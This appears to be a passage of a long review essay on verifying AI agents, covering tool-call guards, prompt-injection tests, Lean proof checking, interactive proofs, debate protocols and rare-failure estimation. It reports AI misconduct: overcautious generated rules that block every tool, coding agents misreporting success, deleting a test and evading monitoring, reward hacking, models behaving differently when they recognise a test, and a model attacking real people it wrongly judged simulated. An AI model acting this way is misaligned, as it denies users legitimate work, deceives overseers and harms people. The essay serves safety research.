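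In an example from Yu and colleagues, a policy clause told agents to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. A language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could get past the first step. Another generated rule would have required the customer's approval just to check a flight's status.

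Simple automatic checks caught many such errors, and Yu and colleagues kept only 10 of the 79 rules that the language model had proposed for the airline. They also replayed rules on recorded conversations that had gone well, which during development exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9 percent of the calls it applied to. Some errors remained. A guard like this blocks every call that its own rules forbid, so the violations left in the table are calls that the generated rules allowed but the hand-written reference rules did not.

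Even a change that seems only to add permissions can take some away. Suppose, in an example adapted from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, that a guard has two permissions, one payment to supplier B and one payment to supplier A, and uses the first that fits. The company then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. If the agent pays A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer pay B, though it can now pay A twice. The same researchers developed checks for whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one did. On 51 test revisions, the checks approved all 21 that preserved those sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A revision that passes may still be unsafe, since it may also allow something harmful.

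The code around a verified guard can be wrong too. In Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues' system, the proofs cover the core that makes decisions, but the designers have to trust the Python code that passes calls to it and the data it uses. If a rule requires a report to go only to the address in the company directory, and someone has tampered with the directory, the guard will follow the rule and send the report to the wrong person.

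### Harm that the rules allow

A guard on tool calls doesn't check what the agent writes to people. In the DTap customer-service and travel tests, attacks that aimed to do harm through the agent's reply succeeded in 41 percent of cases without Sankar and colleagues' guard and in 30.2 percent with it. In medicine, some attacks got the agent to give a wrong diagnosis or ignore an allergy, and an agent may not need any tools to give such dangerous advice.

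Permitted tool calls can also do harm. Yu and colleagues' banking rules allow payments to anyone the account has paid before. No money reached the attackers' account, but in 8 of 288 cases the injected instructions led the agent to pay a previous recipient. The guard let these payments through because the policy allowed them.

Several harmless steps can also add up to a harmful one. A program with a $500 limit on each payment can spend $5,000 in ten payments, so the guard at the start of this section tracks the total. An agent might also read a confidential price list and then email a supplier, though either action alone would be normal. A security automaton can catch this sequence, but only if the guard records the necessary facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules about sequences on existing benchmarks and found that the results depended as much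 on what the records included as on what the rules could express. If the records show that the agent sent an email but not where its contents came from, the guard must either forbid all email after the agent reads the price list or risk a leak.

Very flexible tools make this worse. A general command line can read files, send messages and run other programs, so a guard often can't determine what a command will do. Sankar and colleagues' guard blocks such calls, which made up 13 percent of everything it stopped during the DTap attacks. Blocking them is safe, but an agent that writes software would lose its most useful tool.

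### When good and bad actions look the same

*NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks. A fixed list of allowed actions blocked all 30 major changes that managers had approved. A guard that also read the approval records let all 30 through, but it depended on the records being genuine.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that every fixed policy faces this kind of trade-off. Suppose the agent receives an email asking for a travel refund and stating that the department head has approved it. In one case the statement is true, and in the other an attacker has written the same email. If the agent and its guard cannot tell the cases apart, they must make the refund with the same probability *p* in both. They refuse the honest request with probability 1 − *p* and pay the attacker with probability *p*, so the two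 error rates add up to 1 however capable the agent is.

The proof assumes that two such cases exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can check. If the guard can look up the approval in the company's own system, the two cases no longer look the same and the argument doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work more independently. That seems plausible, though a company can also allow some actions only when it can verify the claim.

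AgentDojo's banking test has an example of the trade-off. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the account number appears only in that file. Progent created its rules from the user's request, which didn't mention an account, so the rules didn't stop the agent from paying an account that an attacker had put in the file. Yu and colleagues' rules allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before, which blocked the attack but also blocked payment of the genuine bill.

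A $500 limit on total payments doesn't require the guard to distinguish legitimate payments from fraudulent ones. It blocks a legitimate $600 payment and allows a fraudulent $400 one, but the company can't lose more than $500. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes similar limits for robots, with hardware that restricts their speed, force and reach whatever their software does. Young compares this to a circuit breaker, which responds to the current, so persuasion can't stop it from tripping. The proposal is still an outline, and it suits measurable dangers, such as excessive speed or lost money, better than dangers such as bad advice.

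For larger payments, the company could have the guard ask a person. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues' guard can require approval for an exact call, but it checks only that the approval exists and is unused. It doesn't check whether the reviewer was right to give it. A reviewer who doubts a $600 invoice can phone the supplier. But if the agent asks to install 10,000 lines of new code, the reviewer may understand the code far less well than the agent that wrote it.

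## Can a weaker verifier check a stronger agent?

A reviewer who can't follow 10,000 lines of code may still be able to check a claim about the code if the agent supplies evidence that is easy to check. Suppose a customer with 40 open invoices sends the company a single transfer without saying which invoices it covers. There are about a trillion possible combinations, but if an agent names the right one, a clerk can add up the amounts in a minute, without trusting the agent or knowing how it found the answer. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the same gap between finding and checking evidence for the class NP, where finding the evidence may take exponential time.

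### A proof too long to read

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A formal proof usually has so many steps that a computer has to check them. In Lean, the kernel does this, a small program that accepts a step only if one of its fixed rules allows it. The proof can come from a careless or dishonest author, because the kernel will reject any bad step.

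The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, is an extreme example. It has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading one line every five seconds, day and night, would take more than two and a half years. Sutherland exported the proof as a 62-gigabyte file, and a checker called con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes.

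Before certifying the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed four things, following Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging AI-written proofs:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one.
4. Independent checkers accept the proof.

No proof checker can confirm that a formal statement means what people intend it to mean. Xena gives the example of a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's last theorem but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that statement would pass. A greater danger is a statement that is true but weaker than the one people care about, because its proof can pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released about 290 mathematics papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code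 doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had carefully vetted that line. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. People therefore had to understand only that line and the definitions behind it, instead of 17 million lines. Other theorems are harder to state. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

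*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks. Every file compiled, and nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. Five days after the original release, researchers at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted the new version. Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could explain why. A 265-page guide to the argument, which Rubinstein drafted with the help of several AI systems, still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

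### Attacking the checker

A capable agent asked for a proof might look for a bug in the kernel instead. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI asked for a proof would exploit one. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being told to.

One defense is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. A stronger defense is to verify the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, closely supervised by Breitner, wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof. The proof doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because it assumes that a certain set theory is consistent.

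The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still contain a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. To go unnoticed, a compiler bug would now have to affect two unrelated compilers in the same way.

When the Riemann proof appeared, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected it, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. This is how a sound but incomplete verifier should behave. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

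### Proof by conversation

Some claims have no obvious short certificate. If the agent says that *no* combination of the 40 invoices matches the transfer, there is no particular set of invoices for the clerk to add up. The agent could write out all trillion sums, but the clerk couldn't check that many.

An interactive proof lets a weak verifier check such a claim by asking questions. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s, and Babai proposed a similar one. The prover can have unlimited computing power, while the verifier must finish in polynomial time and can flip coins. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives the two requirements:

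- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a small probability called the soundness error.

This guarantee is slightly weaker than strict soundness, which requires that the verifier never certify a false claim. But the verifier can make the probability of error as small as needed by repeating the conversation with new coin flips. If a false claim passes one conversation with probability 1/4, it passes all ten with probability less than one in a million.

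### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol, due to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, checks a claim about a sum with a huge number of terms. Here is a version with only four. Take the polynomial

g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y,

and suppose the prover claims that its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 10. They do, since the values are 0, 3, 1 and 6. The verifier wants to confirm this without adding them up. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

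1. The prover adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as a variable, and sends the result, h(x) = 4x + 3.
2. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 3 + 7 = 10. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates h(5) = 23. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23.
3. The prover sends k(y) = g(5, y) = 13y + 5.
4. The verifier checks that k(0) + k(1) = 5 + 18 = 23. It picks another random number, say 7, and calculates k(7) = 96.
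5. The verifier calculates g(5, 7) = 70 + 5 + 21 = 96 from the original formula. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 12. It can't send the true h, because 3 + 7 isn't 12. It might send 6x + 3, which passes the first check because 3 + 9 = 12. But two different lines meet in at most one point, and this one meets h only at x = 0. When the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 33 instead of 23, so the prover has another false claim to defend. It might send 11y + 11, since 11 + 22 = 33. That line meets the true one only at y = 3. When the verifier picks 7, the false line gives 88 but the formula gives 96, so the verifier rejects.

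The prover escapes detection only if one of the two random numbers lands where a false line meets the true one. The probability of this is at most 2/101, or about 2 percent. With *n* variables, each raised to at most the power *d*, and arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, the soundness error is at most *nd*/*p*. For 40 variables, powers up to 10 and a prime of about 10^18, that is about 4 in 10^16. The sum then has about a trillion terms, but the verifier only has to read 40 short polynomials and evaluate g once.

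This lets a verifier check that something never happens. If g equals 1 for every combination that breaks a rule and 0 for every other, the sum counts the violations, and a sum of zero means there are none. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) covers the protocol in the proof assistant Isabelle, so a computer can check proofs about the method itself.

As *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, recounts, Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The reverse is also true, so

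IP = PSPACE,

where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. PSPACE includes the question of whether a finite system satisfies a temporal-logic specification, and *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker whose results come with interactive certification. It doesn't include EXPSPACE-complete or undecidable problems, so interactive proofs offer no way around Rice's theorem.

An honest prover may have to add up all trillion terms, and for some problems in PSPACE, nobody knows a practical way to compute the prover's answers. Many systems also use an argument, which, unlike sumcheck, is sound only against provers with limited computing power. That is less reassuring when the prover is an AI system more capable than the protocol's designers.

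### Why the prover can know the method

A contrapredictive agent can defeat a predictor if it can compute the predictor's conclusion. In sumcheck, by contrast, the prover can't cheat even if it knows the verifier's entire program, because the program doesn't determine the random numbers. The prover has to commit to a polynomial before it sees the next random number.

The order is essential because a prover that knew the first random number would be 5 could claim that the sum is 12 and send 15x + 49. This passes the first check, because 49 + 64 = 113, which leaves a remainder of 12. At x = 5 it gives 124, which leaves 23, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the conversation, and the verifier would accept a false claim. A verifier with a predictable random-number generator therefore has no protection.

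The claim also has to be about something the verdict can't change. The four values add up to 10 whether or not the verifier accepts. Random questions don't help with a claim like "this program will pay" if the program can wait for the verdict and then do the opposite.

### Models that prove their answers

Developers usually report a model's average accuracy, which is little help in judging whether a particular answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The model succeeds on most inputs drawn from some distribution, but the verifier's soundness holds for every input and every model, including one trying to deceive it.

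Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. It can prove this by supplying the numbers −1 and 3:

- 6 divides both 84 and 30, so it is a common divisor.
- (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6.

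The verifier needs only a little arithmetic, and the model can't prove a wrong answer.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to do this in two ways. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that ended with the verifier accepting. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generates its own proofs and learns from the ones the verifier accepts. Papernotes' summary, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, reports that transcript learning with annotated transcripts produced a correct answer and an accepted proof 96 percent of the time. In the other 4 percent of cases, the user at least knows that there is no accepted proof, whereas the user of a model that is right 99 percent of the time without proofs can't tell which answers are wrong.

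This approach requires someone to write a verifier for the task, which is easy for divisors and much harder for legal advice. The 2025 version, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, keeps the fixed verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Hammond and Adam-Day, trains the verifier as well as the prover. This extends the idea to tasks where nobody can write a verifier, but a learned verifier may have blind spots that a prover can find.

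People can also act as verifiers, but they make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that its authors' earlier guarantees assumed an idealized verifier and independent rounds. Someone who overlooks a flaw once is likely to overlook it again, so ten rounds with the same reviewer may be little better than one.

### Debates with a human judge

If no program can recognize a good answer, people may still be able to judge small parts of one. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a debate in which one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person settles a narrow dispute between them. Their theoretical results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

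*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, removed that assumption. Suppose the first debater argues in 10,000 written steps that a program is safe to install. The second reads them all and points to one that is wrong, and a person judges only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. The results extend to human judgments that vary at random, and the researchers formalized the main theorem for that case in Lean. But the first debater has to write out the entire argument, which may be extremely long, in steps that a person could judge.

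Recursive debate avoids this. The first debater splits its claim into a few smaller ones, the second disputes one of them, and they repeat the process on the disputed claim until it is small enough for a person to judge. If each round halves the argument, 14 rounds are enough to reduce 10,000 steps to one.

This method can fail because a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where nobody can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Beth Barnes. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into, say, ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false. The honest debater can only guess which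 one, and will be wrong nine times out of ten if each range is equally likely to contain the factor. Similar obfuscation arose without prompting in Barnes's experiments.

In prover-estimator debate, a prover splits the claim into parts, and its opponent, the estimator, assigns them probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. Here the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90 percent likely to be true. These estimates imply that the number isn't prime. The prover earns a reward only by choosing a part whose probability is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. Since the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it gains very little.

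Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees:

- **Completeness.** An honest prover can secure a certain minimum expected reward against any estimator, if it can answer every question that comes up and its argument is stable.
- **Soundness.** For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's expected reward low, using a limited number of calls to the prover's own abilities. This holds even if the argument is unstable.

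An argument is ρ-stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most of them do is 4-stable. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be right is only 10-stable, because an error in any step makes it fail. To stay sound, the protocol may reject a correct argument that isn't stable enough, so it isn't complete.

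The theorem's bound on the estimator's computation is high. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, this is 1/4,096. The estimator has to keep its errors below that level, and the bound grows with the inverse square of the error, which is more than 16 million in this example. The bound also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each step. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. A real estimator might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

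Sumcheck's guarantee holds for every claim, whereas this one holds only on average over questions. It also applies to training only if training reaches an equilibrium of the game. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error that the original definition of stability had introduced into the main theorem, so even a proof about a safety protocol may need an independent check.

There is less experimental evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges, and that there are some signs debate makes judgments more accurate on standard datasets. Those experiments don't test the assumptions of the new theorem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover for computations that rely on human judgments. A company using such a protocol wouldn't have to worry about two AI systems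 cooperating to mislead the judge.

### A correct answer from an unsafe agent

These methods establish that a particular claim or answer is correct, but not how the agent will behave elsewhere. A model that proves its greatest common divisors are correct could still give dangerous medical advice, and we can't infer from the Riemann proof what Claude would do with access to a bank account.

A file containing a correct proof can still be dangerous, because compiling Lean code can run other code hidden in it. Xena describes using a sandbox, an isolated environment, to compile 13 million lines that Anthropic's AI had written to prove Fermat's last theorem. For the Riemann proof, the final checks ran on an exported file that couldn't execute anything.

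A proof can cover an agent's future behavior if the claim is about that behavior. An example is a proof that a program, or the guard around it, never pays more than $500.

This doesn't conflict with Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's result that no interactive verifier can judge every robot correctly. Their verifier has a much harder task than the one in an interactive proof. It must reach a definite "yes" or "no" about every robot after a finite test, without being given a proof, and the robot can act on the verdict.

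A verifier that requires proof that a robot will obey the speed limit can reject a robot that does the opposite of whatever the verdict predicts. If verdicts must match behavior, this rejection is a mistake, because the robot then obeys the limit, but it does no harm. A robot with a speed governor can come with a proof that it will obey the limit after either verdict, so the verifier can tell the robot "yes" and still be right.

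## What can tests and safety cases guarantee in the open world?

Engineers can prove that a speed governor will keep a robot under its limit, but nobody knows how to prove that an agent will never pay for goods that didn't arrive. For requirements like this, a company has to rely mainly on tests.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 test invoices without making a wrong payment. If it gets each invoice wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of a clean result in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*pn*), which is about 5 percent when *pn* = 3. So after *n* tests without a failure, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below

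3/*n*.

Here the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5 percent. An agent that failed at exactly that rate would make about 300 wrong payments in a million invoices. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but these tests can't show that. An agent that fails once in 10,000 invoices would pass the same tests 37 percent of the time and then make about 100 wrong payments in a million. To lower the bound to one failure per million, the company would need three million clean tests.

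Published safety evaluations often report finding no failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate." In one of their examples, a study found no cheating of a certain kind in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with as many as about 1,070 failures in a million runs.

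The bound is about how often failures happen, so it doesn't conflict with Agarwal's argument that finitely many queries can't certify behavior on every input. The bound depends on several assumptions.

The test invoices have to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Suppose the agent mishandles every invoice in euros, but the company tested only invoices in dollars. If 1 percent of real invoices are in euros, the agent will make 10,000 wrong payments in a million, not 300. If a fraudster discovers the weakness and sends only euro invoices, the agent will mishandle all of them.

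The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a language model produced the 10,000 invoices by rewording 100 originals, and the agent treats every version of an original alike. The company has then effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3 percent, or 30,000 wrong payments in a million.

Whoever grades the tests has to recognize a failure. A grader who misses half of them, at random, doubles the bound.

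Finally, the agent has to behave the same way in tests as in real use. If it behaves well only when it recognizes a test, even a billion passed tests would not show how it behaves otherwise.

### Tests made from real conversations

Building tests from real use can make them more representative. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers used the results to forecast how common each kind would be after release.

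Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates measured later. They were best at predicting large changes. In 13 comparisons where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times, compared with 7 for a standard set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

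The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning reward in training without doing what the designers wanted). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the test environment and the real one, especially in the tools the model could use. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So a test that uses real users' questions may still be unrepresentative if the environment in which the model acts on them differs from the real one.

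Some failures are common enough to measure directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

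If a failure happens once in 100,000 runs, an auditor needs hundreds of thousands of ordinary runs to measure its rate well. Researchers have developed several methods that require fewer runs.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues measured how likely each prompt in a limited set was to produce a failure. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of prompts, and they used this pattern to forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many prompts.

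Reichherzer and colleagues use a version of the model in which the failure is common, and work backward. One of their tests uses Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned to compare secret passwords safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because the time this takes can reveal information about the secret. Two thousand runs typically show no failures. The researchers know the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token before and after fine-tuning, so they can define a family of models by

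log *p*_α = log *p*_before + α(log *p*_before − log *p*_after) + a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 gives the original. A positive α exaggerates the difference in the other direction, undoing the fine-tuning and then going further. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a value of α that makes failures common. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs.
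2. Use the probabilities of those 124 failing answers to calculate how fast the failure rate changes with α.
3. Assume that the logarithm of the rate continues in a straight line, and follow the line back to α = −1.

Suppose the rate fell to a fifth with each step of 1. Going from 4.5 to −1 would then reduce it from 12 percent to about 1.7 in 100,000. If it fell only to a quarter with each step, the result would be 5.9 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope can more than triple the estimate. Even so, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 graded runs and some ungraded ones.

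Other methods guide the sampling toward failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by breaking each into a chain of more likely steps. For example, six steps with a probability of 1/10 each give one in a million, and an auditor can estimate each step with a modest number of samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts effort to partly written answers that look more likely to end in the failure. But it can be hard to tell which answers those are. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a perfect guide would give the probability of eventual failure at every point in an answer. Before the first token, that probability is the one the auditor is trying to estimate.

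All of these methods need someone to specify the failure in advance. Reichherzer and colleagues also make their estimates for particular prompts, so their method wouldn't reveal that an agent mishandles euros if nobody had thought to try an invoice in euros.

### When an agent recognizes a test

Under the revelation condition, an agent can defeat a prediction because it sees the prediction before acting. The practical counterpart is test recognition, where the agent's behavior depends on whether a verifier seems to be present. The agent doesn't need to know what she expects. Keeping her verdict secret doesn't help, because the agent can respond to the test before she reaches one.

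The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

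Given the 96 percent figure, an evaluator can't assume that Mythos 5.2 is unaware of the test. The figure doesn't show that the model behaved badly, or differently, in 96 percent of cases, because a model can consider that it might be in a test but not believe it, or believe it and still act the same way. It may also often wonder about tests in real use. In the worst case, the model would never fail when it considers that it might be in a test, and would never consider this in real use. The tests would then show only 4 percent of the real failure rate. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the real failure rate would be 75 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000, or up to 7,500 failures in a million uses.

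Researchers have to measure how recognition changes behavior to find out how far the truth is from this worst case. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's own audit, the model's internal activity appeared to connect its awareness of a test with a choice it made. That figure is closer to what an auditor needs to know than the 96 percent, but it doesn't show whether awareness made the choices better or worse.

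The available experiments disagree about whether models behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, run in one environment, that added a sentence telling models they were in a benchmark of agent behavior. The added sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognizes could understate its cheating by a factor of about five, while the same test would be fairly accurate for Fable 5.1.

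*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the purpose of the evaluation did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A poor score can therefore be as misleading as a good one, because a model may do badly on a test when it has misunderstood the test's purpose.

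A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that in reconstructions of the incident, the model often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. This seems right, since an agent that harms people whenever it wrongly believes they are simulated is dangerous.

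Tests based on real use are harder for models to recognize. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in their simulated deployments as in real conversations, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. But in an earlier study, UK AISI found that every model it examined could reliably tell its test scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. A proof doesn't have this problem because it covers every input, whether or not the agent thinks the input is a test. A runtime guard also enforces its limit regardless of what the agent believes.

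### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Some researchers want proofs to replace most of this testing. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only way to control AI systems that are much smarter than people. Their main reason was that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. AI, rather than people, could find the proofs, and a simple program could check them. Tegmark and Omohundro also proposed hardware that operates only when it has a proof that its rules are satisfied.

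*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, turned this into a general framework with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

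The shield that kept a bank account from being overdrawn is a small example. Its world model listed the payments that might enter and leave the account, its specification was that the balance never becomes negative, and an algorithm computed which actions were safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow probabilistic guarantees, such as a proof that the account has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being overdrawn in a year.

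The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency created Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program directed by Dalrymple, to develop such systems. The program aimed to try them in areas such as running electricity grids, where engineers already have good models.

By late 2026, progress on the three components was very uneven. AI could write small programs with proofs and had helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct. Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that machines would find difficult proofs therefore looks well founded. But faster proving doesn't provide a specification or a world model. Großmann still objects that guarantees of this kind are only as good as those two components, and that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a very strong assumption.

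### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson developed the objection about world models in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it applies to a physical system only if the symbols describe that system accurately. An accurate description requires correct rules for how the system changes and precise enough data about its present state. Dickson argues that we have neither for the threats people worry about most, and that better AI won't soon provide them.

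To prove that a machine making DNA to order will never produce anything harmful to people, we would need a model of how any possible sequence might affect a human body. Proving that the machine refuses every sequence on a list is much easier, but the list may not include every dangerous sequence.

Dickson also points out that anyone can recheck a mathematical proof written in Lean, but somebody has to inspect a machine to know that a proof about it still applies. The machine may have worn out, or someone may have tampered with it.

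One reply is that a world model doesn't have to be accurate in detail if it allows for a wide enough range of possibilities. The account's shield failed when wages rose from $300 to $350 because its model fixed them at exactly $300. If the model had allowed for any amount up to $500, the proof would have covered the increase. But the company would then have to keep $500 in the account before payday, and with a balance of $400, it couldn't pay any invoices. A model that allowed for everything that might happen to a human body could forbid every useful action.

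Another reply is that engineers already rely on imperfect models. They design bridges with calculations, safety margins and measurements, without simulating every atom. This is a good reason to use models, though the result is no longer a guarantee by proof alone. If the proof gives a probability of failure of at most ε when the model is right, and the model has a probability δ of being wrong, then

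probability of failure ≤ ε + δ.

With ε at one in a million and δ at 1 percent, the bound is just over 1 percent. Improving the proof would barely lower the bound, so the company should spend its effort checking the model.

These replies work best when the agent can affect the world only through a few well-understood channels, such as payments from one account. They are much weaker when its output is advice or a new chemical, because the effects then depend on what people do next and on natural processes. Dickson's argument therefore seems right about the broadest claims for proof, but it still allows many guarantees about narrower systems.

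### Which values, and whose?

Suppose somebody did have a perfect model of the world. They would still need a specification, and Großmann argues that human values don't provide a fixed one, for three reasons:

- People disagree about what an AI system should aim for.
- Even when they agree, it is hard to learn what they want from what they do, or to know which actions would achieve it.
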